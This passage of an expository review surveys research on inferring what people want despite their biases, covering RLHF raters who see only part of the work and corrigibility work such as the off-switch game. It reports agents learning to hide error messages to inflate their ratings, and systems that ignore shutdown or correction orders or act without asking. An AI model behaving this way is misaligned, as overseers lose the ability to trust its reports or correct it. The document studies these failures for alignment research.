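A more serious weakness is that Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is complicated. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by running the two together. The correct explanation would then be about as short as that program, and the degenerate ones, which have to contain the same program, would have no advantage.

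Physics seems to work this way. A law that listed everything that happens would fit every observation, but the known laws and a description of the starting conditions are together far shorter than the list. The brain may be different. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes. If he is right, the shortest program may contain no separate reward function. Even in the favourable case, the correct and degenerate explanations would be nearly the same length.

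Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting only the planner's length, or only the reward function's, would fail because each degenerate explanation makes one of them trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting the time a program takes to run, and sketch a proof that the indifferent explanation would still be among the simplest.

There may not always be a correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call a split *reasonable* if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They can't define the term more exactly, because an exact definition would probably solve the problem. But people's judgements about rationality vary. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

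Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often match. The impossibility result applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions they didn't learn from observation. A designer could write some of these into a system. Assuming people want something rules out the indifferent explanation, assuming they don't aim for what they like least rules out the contrary one, and assuming they sometimes fail rules out the greedy one.

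With these assumptions, a system still can't distinguish the tempted employee from a colleague who likes snacks but sometimes forgets to take one. It needs a more specific assumption, for instance that people who hide the biscuit tin from themselves would rather eat fewer biscuits.

### The first serious trial

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn the planner from data with only a few such assumptions. They used simulated people so that they could check the inferred goals against the true ones. Each simulated person moved around 14-by-14 grids with walls. Seven squares in each grid carried rewards or penalties, and any move could send the person sideways instead.

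There were six kinds of planner. One was perfectly rational, and one looked only a few steps ahead. A third was overconfident that its moves would go as intended, and a fourth was underconfident. The last two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but one of them foresaw its own temptation and took a longer route to avoid it. Each kind also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar grids. They then compared two further assumptions:

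- **Some goals are known.** The system learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.
- **People are close to rational.** The system first trained its planner to imitate perfectly rational behaviour. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples of the person's behaviour.

The planner was a neural network built to imitate a standard planning calculation, which works out each square's value from the values of its neighbours. It was *differentiable*, so the training procedure could calculate how a small change to the planner or the rewards would alter the predicted moves, and adjust either to improve the fit.

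To score a method, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured how much true reward it collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table shows averages over the simulated people with and without noise.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes perfect rationality | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Neural planner, assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 | 80 |
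| Neural planner, learns from known goals | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Neural planner, starts rational and then learns | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Neural planner, learns without the rational start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect rationality | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Among the neural planners, learning the bias worked better on average than assuming either kind of rationality. But the neural planner also introduced errors. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, the exact calculation scored 98%, while the neural planner trained on known goals scored only 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

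The table supports that conclusion for people without noise. The exact planner scored 96% even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six. This is probably because most biased people still headed for the best square, and a system can do well if it identifies that square. For noisy people, the learned planners did far better than the exact one. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done as well as they did, but the results don't include one.

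The version without the rational start illustrates the impossibility argument. It collected less than 3% of the possible reward, yet it predicted people's moves better than any other method. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 62–73% of moves, compared with 56–64% for the version that started rational and 20–26% for the exact planner. Moves are hard to predict when several are equally good, but anyone choosing a method by its predictions would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

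### Tasks where the goal is known

Observers can sometimes study a person's beliefs or biases in a task where the person's goal is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis. Researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and could then work out from the directions of the serves how the server believed each direction affected the chance of winning.

Even when an agent's goal is known, its behaviour doesn't fully reveal its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that has a known goal and correctly predicts the effects of its treatments. Two different sets of beliefs about how treatment, blood pressure and disease are connected fit everything the system has done, but they imply different treatments for patients who also take a drug for blood pressure. The same reasoning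 applies to a competent doctor.

Biases that an observer learns from one task may also not apply to another. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way across tasks, but they call this a strong assumption because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. For example, a tennis player who judges serves accurately may still be too optimistic about deadlines.

Economists often assume they know the value of just one action in every situation, rather than the whole goal. For example, they may assume that doing nothing is always worth 0, then calculate the other values from that. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model will still fit past behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

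### Other evidence about the same person

A system may also misread a person because it can't see what happened to them. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, but a customer remembers half of the bad meals as good. The customer then remembers 70% of the meals as good. If they misremember every restaurant this way, they will behave exactly like a customer with an accurate memory in a town with better restaurants.

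Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that no method can use choices alone to tell two such customers apart. In their simulations, classifiers given only the choices were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. An observer who could also see the outcomes, here the quality of the meals, did learn which customer was biased.

A system could also test a person for biases. Biechy and colleagues simulated users with confirmation bias, who discount bad results more heavily the more confident they are in an option. The system made the user's chosen option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave up on it, while biased users kept choosing it. After 16 failures in a row, the system could separate the two groups almost completely. A gentler version, which never forced a user to choose a particular option, took 27 rounds.

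Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 failures far too disruptive for real use, and say systems should never fabricate outcomes. They leave open which tests would expose a fixed distortion such as the customer's memory, and whether observers could detect confirmation bias without any test.

Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her action is the same either way, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could inspect that reasoning might be able to tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each part of it referred to.

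People's choices also change as they discover what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's choices approach the best ones over time, it can identify the favourite by predicting whatever the viewer chose last, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer likes the other kinds. If the observer also assumes that the viewer follows the noisy-rationality rule with a known β, it can estimate those values from how often the viewer chooses each kind.

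### Models of named biases

Designers can instead tell the system which biases to look for. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman took this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). Armstrong and Mindermann describe the method as using Bayes' rule to infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, at the same time as preferences.

One of these biases is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which value drops steeply over the first few days of a delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a person divides the value of any payment by 1 + 0.2 × the number of days until it arrives. The table shows how they would value two payments.

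| When the person chooses | $100 | $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the $100 is due | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
| On the day the $100 is due | 100 | 91.7 | $100 |

A person with a constant discount factor would never change their mind like this. If the system considers only constant and hyperbolic discounting, the reversal is strong evidence for hyperbolic discounting. It can then infer that someone who takes a longer route home that avoids a bakery does so because they expect to give in if they pass the door, not because they like walking.

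This works because the designer has ruled out other explanations, such as that the person sincerely wants different things on different days. The designer has also decided that the impatience is a mistake, and therefore that the system should help the person get the $110.

The designer's list of biases may also leave out the one that matters. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that knows only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

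A broader model can cover many mistakes without specifying each one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners who think a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. The system can infer a goal even from a plan that fails, because such a planner would sometimes reach a dead end while pursuing that goal. This still assumes that the failure came from limited planning and not from a wish to fail.

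### What this means for language models

Training a language model never requires it to separate what people want from their mistakes. A model could perfectly continue the employee's diary, including every snack, without determining whether anyone should order more snacks.

Unlike a record of behaviour alone, such as which snacks someone chose, text is full of people judging behaviour. People write that they regret something, or that a friend is fooling himself. A model that learns to predict such text also learns to reproduce these judgements, and with them many of the normative assumptions people share.

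This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. During training, a sentence like "I wish I'd left the biscuits alone" is just more behaviour for the model to predict. Anyone who treats it as evidence of what the writer wants is assuming that regrets reveal goals better than actions do. That assumption is often sensible, but people also express regret to be polite. Developers rely on a similar assumption when they let a model act on its own account of what a user wants.

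The judgements a model picks up from people can also be wrong. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o tended to overestimate how rational people are, as human observers do. A model's judgements may also be skewed towards those of the cultures that wrote most of its training text.

Biechy and colleagues also used a language model as the observer in their tests for bias. At its best, it scored a biased user higher than an unbiased one 92% of the time, but it was less accurate at classifying a particular user as biased or unbiased. It detected signs of the bias but set the threshold for calling a user biased poorly.

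## Can people's ratings and answers correct the error?

If behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from their mistakes, a system could ask people what they want or have them rate what it does. But ratings and answers are behaviour too, so the system can learn from them only by assuming something about how people give them. Suppose the office system asks the employee who is trying to give up snacks whether to keep ordering them, and the employee says yes. If the system assumes that people answer frankly, it will keep ordering. If it assumes that people say yes to avoid spoiling things for their colleagues, it learns almost nothing from the answer.

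An error in the system's model of people can make it misinterpret any feedback meant to correct that error, including a command to stop. Feedback can still help, but how much depends on what the system assumes about the person giving it.

### A rater who sees only part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally assumes that raters know what they are rating. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, examine what happens when they don't. In their main example, an AI agent installs software, and the rater sees only a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages, so a failed installation can leave nothing in the log. A rater who finds no mention of the installation can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed attempt.

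The table gives invented values for each outcome. It assumes that a rater who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so they rate the result at 0.25 × (−8) = −2.

| Outcome | True value | What the log shows | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation works | 10 | Success | 10 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −5 | Error | −5 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −8 | Nothing | −2 |
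| Agent doesn't try | 0 | Nothing | −2 |

If installations work half the time, an agent that shows its errors has an average true value and an average rating of 2.5, while an agent that hides them has a true value of 1 and a rating of 4. Training on these ratings will teach the agent to hide its errors, and collecting more of them will only strengthen that tendency. The agent that shows its errors would get the higher rating only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

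Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate its results. A rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices real value to prove it did the work. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent did nothing. The agent therefore learns to print a long report that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ratings favour behaviour that isn't really the best, that behaviour must involve at least one of these two problems. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a log that depends only on what happened, not on chance.

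With accurate information about what the rater saw and believed, the system could interpret the ratings correctly. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four tests. Standard training missed the best behaviour in all four. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

In the remaining test, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the ratings can't show whether the rater values success with and without suppression equally. The system could therefore infer that success with errors suppressed was worth more.

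### Working out what the rater thought they saw

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. It recalls an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A system that accounted for this mistake could treat the approval as evidence that people value grasping.

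The earlier work represented a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, and assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security flaw. Two equations then connect what the rater wants to the ratings:

true quality = sum of (amount of each feature present × value of that feature)

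rating = sum of (amount the rater believes is present × value of that feature)

A *human belief model* specifies the features, how much of each is really present, how much the rater believes is present, and any limits on the values the rater could hold. The system is given this model and the ratings, and has to work out the rater's values.

The table simplifies one of their examples. The rater values working code at 3 and a security flaw at −5, but the system has no access to these values.

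| Code sample | What it contains | What the rater believes it contains | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works | Works | 3 |
| B | Works, has a flaw | Works | 3 |
| C | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −2 |

Suppose the system has ratings only for A and B. If it assumes that the rater notices everything, it will conclude that flaws don't matter to the rater, since B scored as well as A despite its flaw. If it accounts for the rater having missed that flaw, it can't tell from these ratings whether the rater hates flaws or even likes them.

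The second system can now use sample C to calculate that a flaw is worth −5. The first system has two flawed samples rated 3 and −2, so its best compromise is to value a flaw at −2.5. One well-chosen item is enough to correct the inference, but only if the system accounts for what the rater missed.

Lang and Forré use *ambiguity* for the differences in true quality that remain possible once the ratings are known. It disappears if the real features of everything the system might produce can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the rater believed they saw. Ratings can therefore be enough to determine true quality even when raters make mistakes, as long as the raters sometimes notice each feature that matters. If no rater ever notices a certain kind of flaw, the system can't learn from any number of ratings how much people would object to it.

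Prior knowledge about people can replace some of the ratings. In another example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the system estimates how much she values rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Without her rating of the only scary story, it can't estimate how much she values scariness. It could fill the gap if it were given the rule that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. But this uses a general belief about children in place of evidence about Alice, and if she is an exception, the three remaining ratings won't show it.

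### Using a language model to represent the rater

No designer can list every feature a rater cares about. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model of the rater's beliefs can replace the true one, and they propose a condition called *belief model covering*. One model covers another if, for any values a rater could hold under the second, the first can reproduce both the true quality of everything and the ratings. If a model covers the true one and leaves no ambiguity, the system can infer what the rater wants without knowing the true model.

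A broader model is more likely to cover the rater, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. In one example, a rater watches a robot hand press a button from below and can't see whether the hand and the button are near the top or the bottom of the scene. The rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation. A model that distinguishes every position but assumes that mirror images are equally good leaves no ambiguity. Without that assumption, the ratings can't rule out that the rater likes a press in one place and dislikes its mirror image.

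Lang and Forré propose building a covering model from a capable language model. Its activations would serve as the features, because researchers have found that simple weighted sums of activations often correspond to concepts people use. A system following this proposal would take three steps:

1. Run a version of the model that understands the work only as well as the rater does, on the material the rater saw.
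2. Train a probe on that version's activations to predict the ratings.
3. Attach the same probe to the full model, which sees everything and understands it better, and use the result as the measure of quality.

The first step is the hardest. If the rater only lacks information, it may be enough to show the model only what the rater saw. If the rater also misunderstands things, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model from its training. They acknowledge that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its activations.

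Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works, and it partly shifts the original problem to the language model, which now needs an accurate model of people to represent how raters misunderstand things. If it predicts that raters will notice flaws they actually miss, the system will again infer that people don't mind those flaws. An earlier copy of a model might also miss different things than a person would.

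The system's account of the rater may not have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But the guarantee weakens as the ratings come closer to leaving ambiguity.

### What raters believe about the system's abilities

Even raters who see everything may disagree about what the system can do. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and one who thinks it might swerve will prefer the inland road, though both want to arrive quickly and safely. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs change people's preferences.

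Researchers recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group watched a simulated car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, the second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. All of these showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

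After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the chance that they are less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the size of the effect in ordinary ratings is uncertain.

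A system that ignores these beliefs might infer from ratings that favor slow driving that people enjoy slow journeys, when in fact they distrust its skills. It could then keep driving slowly after those skills had improved.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm. Let δ be the gap between the value a rater expects from an action and the value they would need to expect for their ratings to train the best achievable agent. Let γ be the discount factor. Then

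loss in the agent's total reward ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.9, an error of 2 units in the rater's estimate can leave the agent up to 20 units worse off. The proof assumes that raters compare single actions without noise and that the trained agent respects every preference.

To see what happens outside these assumptions, they trained agents to cross a small grid with cliffs. The agents made some moves at random, and the simulated raters had different beliefs about how often this happened. Higher scores are better.

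| Share of moves that were random | Score when raters assumed none | Score when raters knew the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs among raters helped with the clumsier agents, but at 10% the agent did better when raters wrongly assumed it was flawless. The experiment therefore only partly supports the idea that raters should know an agent's limits. Dandekar and colleagues still recommend telling raters about known limitations and regularly showing them what the current version can do.

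### When a better question helps more than more ratings

Collecting more ratings reduces one kind of error but not another. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) prove this for a case where the system, not the rater, sees only part of the situation, as when it has to estimate a user's intentions from what they type. They prove a limit on the error in the inferred reward. Part of that limit comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as more are collected, but another part comes from the system's inaccurate model of what it can't see and does not shrink.

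Suppose each part is 1 unit after 100 comparisons, and the first part is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons, the first part will be 0.1 units and the second will still be 1.

Zolnouri and Cayci also show that mistakes about the hidden situation don't build up without limit if the situation changes quickly enough. This condition fails for anything about a person that never changes, so the guarantee might cover a passing mood but not a permanent bias.

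Suppose the system knows that the employee snacks on 80% of afternoons and considers two explanations equally likely. Either the employee has a liking for snacks of 1.39 units, or the employee has a 1-unit preference for abstaining that temptation overrides. Observing more afternoons can't help the system distinguish between these explanations, but asking a different kind of question can.

The system could instead ask in the morning, with no snacks in sight, whether to order any. With β at 1, the first explanation predicts a yes 80% of the time and the second 27%. A single no raises the probability of the second explanation, temptation, from 50% to 79%, and three independent noes raise it to 98%.

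The question can help even if the designers never thought of temptation. A system that assumes only noisy rationality can explain the afternoon responses or the morning ones, but not both, because no single preference produces a yes 80% of the time in the afternoon and 27% in the morning. The mismatch shows that the model is wrong, but not how. The system still needs a normative assumption to decide which answer reflects what the employee wants, since people may turn down snacks in the morning to sound virtuous.

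A system that chooses its own questions may never ask in the morning. Such systems usually pick the question whose answer would most reduce their uncertainty about which of the explanations they already consider is right. After a year of afternoon data, a system that assumes noisy rationality is almost certain that the preference is 1.39, so it will calculate that asking in the morning would teach it almost nothing. To find errors that all of a system's explanations share, designers would have to make it ask some questions whose answers it expects to predict correctly.

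*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is that people who teach robots can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but forget to keep the cup away from people. A standard system would infer that the distance to people doesn't matter much. The paper's method uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the teacher neglected. The robot then discards what it had inferred about those features and asks the person to choose between movements that differ in them. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

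In simulations, the robot's behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with a standard method that also chose informative questions, and 30.8% higher in the best case. The standard method had to use its early questions to correct false conclusions drawn from the demonstrations.

In a study with 12 people, the new way of choosing questions and the explanations both helped the robot learn what it was supposed to value. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature itself. Participants found the questions easier with explanations, but some disliked focusing on one feature. The simulations suggest that this objection was justified, because answers about a single feature don't show how to weigh it against the others.

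This method corrects a robot's beliefs about one person's priorities. It still relies on the noisy-rationality formula to interpret the answers, so it wouldn't reveal that the formula is wrong about people in general.

### Changing the raters to fit the formula

Designers can also leave the formula alone and change how people give feedback. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move and gains one per coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants compared short stretches of driving.

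The usual formula assumes that people prefer the stretch that collected more points. Another formula assumes that they prefer the one with better decisions, even if the benefits come later. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. Without guidance, participants tended to judge by decisions, so the usual formula was wrong about them.

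The researchers tried to move people towards each formula by showing them the score it gave each stretch, teaching them to calculate the score themselves, or rewording the question. The table shows whether people's choices then fitted the intended formula significantly better than those of an unguided group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards points | Towards decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
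| Displaying the scores | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then rating the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching, then rating a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes | No |

Displaying the scores isn't practical because the system would already have to know what people value. The effects of teaching people to judge decisions didn't carry over to a new game, probably because the calculation tired them. Rewording the question as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had small effects. In a version of the game with random events, one rewording significantly shifted people towards a formula the researchers hadn't intended.

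In most conditions, the system also learned a reward function that led to good play more often. The clearest exception was teaching people to judge by points in the same game, which made the results worse even though people followed the formula.

One objection is that this changes people to suit the system. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. Their experiments can't test that claim, because the researchers told participants how many points everything was worth. People rating a chatbot's advice bring their own values, and training them to look only at immediate outcomes might make them stop reporting reckless decisions that happened to turn out well. The system would also learn from people who had practised following its formula, then serve people who hadn't.

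The objection is weaker against rewording the question, because no wording is neutral and a designer has to choose one. It is weaker still against Dandekar and colleagues' advice to tell raters what a car can do, because this corrects a false belief.

### Whose ratings?

Even accurate ratings describe only the people who gave them. Suppose one user in ten holds a certain view. If a developer picks ten raters at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them holds it, and collecting thousands more ratings from the same ten people won't change that. Real groups of raters may be less representative than a random sample, for instance if they all live in one country.

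Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem if the system treats disagreement as noise. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer advice to take the $45 from the opening example, and three prefer advice to toss the coin. With β at 1, the noisy-rationality formula fits these ratings with a single imaginary person who prefers the first answer by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 units and sometimes chooses the other by mistake, so it treats a difference between people as one person's error rate. A chatbot trained to score as highly as possible would then recommend the $45 to everyone.

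Raters may also answer differently because they know they are teaching a machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they thought it should follow. They also cite research showing that raters interpret the same instructions differently. A system that treats such ratings as direct evidence of what people want for themselves will misinterpret them.

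Ratings are least likely to correct errors that the raters share. Because people overestimate each other's rationality much as GPT-4o does, they will probably give high ratings to chatbot explanations that make the same mistake.

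## When does a wrong view of people lead a system to ignore correction?

A rating only changes what a system learns, but an order to stop has to work immediately, even when the system's own estimates favour carrying on. A system that acts on its estimate of what people want may treat the order as further evidence, weighted by how reliable it thinks people are. If it underestimates their reliability, it may decide that the order is a mistake, in which case its wrong view of people also blocks the correction.

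### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot designed to do what is best for a person, but with uncertainty about what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose an AI agent that looks after a company's computers wants to delete some old files. There is a 60% chance that nobody needs them, in which case deleting them is worth 10, and a 40% chance that somebody does, in which case it is worth −10. Deleting them at once is worth 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking a manager who always knows the answer is worth 6, because the agent gains 10 when the files are useless and loses nothing when they aren't. If the manager gives the wrong answer with probability e, then

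value of asking = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The agent should therefore ask the manager when e is below 0.4. If it believes that the manager's answers are no better than a coin toss, it expects asking to be worth 1 and deleting the files to be worth 2, so it deletes them without asking. If the manager is in fact wrong only 10% of the time, asking would have been worth 5.

With these payoffs, the agent asks only if it thinks the manager is wrong less often than the agent itself is. The table shows what happens as the agent becomes more confident.

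| Agent's confidence that deleting is right | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking a perfect manager | Manager's error rate above which the agent won't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The more confident an agent is, the smaller a mistake about people can be and still make it stop asking. An agent that is 99% confident will stop asking its manager if it thinks the manager errs 2% of the time when the true figure is 0.5%.

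Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is. They also prove that if the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is best only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this to several models of imperfect people, and finds that a robot will keep its off switch only if it has some uncertainty about what they want. Uncertainty isn't sufficient, though, as the agent that was only 60% confident shows.

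A fixed error rate is a simplification, since a noisily rational person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For such a person, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

incentive to wait = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is how much the chance of approval rises, on average, with each extra unit of value, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of people having reasons for their decisions. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if they pressed the switch at random.

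A system is sometimes right to ignore correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. When a system is wrong to ignore correction, designers can't solve the problem by making it more uncertain than its evidence justifies. In simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but beyond a certain point it made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

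### Treating silence as approval

A system can also overestimate people. A robot that assumes its overseer is rational can infer that any proposed action the overseer doesn't stop must be good. This inference fails if the overseer is busy or doesn't understand the proposal.

Suppose the manager never blocks a harmless deletion but notices only half of the harmful ones. If the manager raises no objection, the chance that the files are useless rises from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. An agent that assumes the manager notices everything will put it at 100%.

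That agent will skip precautions it should take. Suppose it could find out for certain whether anyone needs the files, but doing so would reduce the value of the outcome by 1. Deleting without checking is really worth 5, and checking first is worth 6.5. The agent thinks deleting is worth 10 and checking first is worth 9, so it doesn't check. This error is harder to notice than the opposite one, because the agent always asks permission and would stop if told to.

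### When to depart from orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders. Only the person knows how much each feature of an action, such as speed or cost, matters. The robot infers this from the orders, assuming the person is noisily rational, and decides each time whether to obey.

The best possible robot always obeys a person who always orders the best action. But if the person makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of them can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, someone who orders an espresso after fifty evenings of ordering decaf may have pressed the wrong button. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually improve on obedience, but the longer it takes to learn what they want.

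In simulations, a robot whose list of features left out some that people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually did as well as one with the right list. A missing feature is more harmful because it makes sensible orders look like mistakes. For example, a delivery robot that knows about time and cost but not noise may overrule a customer who keeps sending it the long way round to avoid disturbing a hospital.

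A wrong assumption about how often people make mistakes did less damage. Milli and colleagues prove that this error makes no difference to a robot that picks the preferences under which the orders were most probable. In the earlier snack example, halving β doubled the inferred preference but didn't change its direction, and the same happens here to every preference at once. A robot that also uses its prior beliefs doesn't have this protection, although it would be the best robot if its model were correct.

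Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Their simple robot will follow almost any first order, because a single order nearly always makes sense under some set of preferences. But suppose there are three routes, which take 10, 20 and 30 minutes and cost $1, $2 and $3, and the customer orders the middle one. If the robot values routes by a weighted sum of time and cost, no weights make the middle route the best. Someone who wants to save time and money should choose the first, and someone who wants to spend more of both should choose the third. The customer must care about something besides time and cost, or have made a mistake.

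The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action itself if that order were the only one it had seen. If too many orders fail the check, it keeps obeying from then on. In the simulations, this improved results for robots with missing features and didn't worsen them for robots with a complete list.

### When every hypothesis favours carrying on

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such results rely on too much of the system working properly. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which a person and a system pursue the same goal but only the person knows what it is.

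In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which value is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the system value the bad outcome at +54. A faulty system thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. It therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, which is more than the system can gain from the other 95%.

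Letting the person order a shutdown, which has a value of 0, doesn't help. The system assumes that the person gives the right order more than 99% of the time, but none of its hypotheses makes shutting down the best choice, so it must conclude that the order is one of the person's rare mistakes. Assuming that people are usually right therefore doesn't stop a system from ignoring correction if it has ruled out the truth about what they want.

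Carey notes that a wrong *prior*, the probabilities a system starts with, can have the same effect. If the agent from the first example starts out completely certain that the files are useless, no objection from the manager can make it doubt that.

A system's view of people is likely to contain some errors. In a 2023 talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who worked on both the off-switch game and the obedience study, called noisy rationality useful but "completely wrong" as a description of people.

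Carey then tries several ways of making the system shut down.

| Design | Average result |
|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey the shutdown command | Negative |
| The programmers hard-code it to obey | 0.9 |
| It must obey, but can avoid situations where the command works | Negative |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because even a working system shuts itself down |
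| It instead gets what it expected to earn by carrying on | Positive if avoiding the command costs a little, negative if it brings a small gain |

The last design is fragile because a system might gain slightly from avoiding shutdown, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

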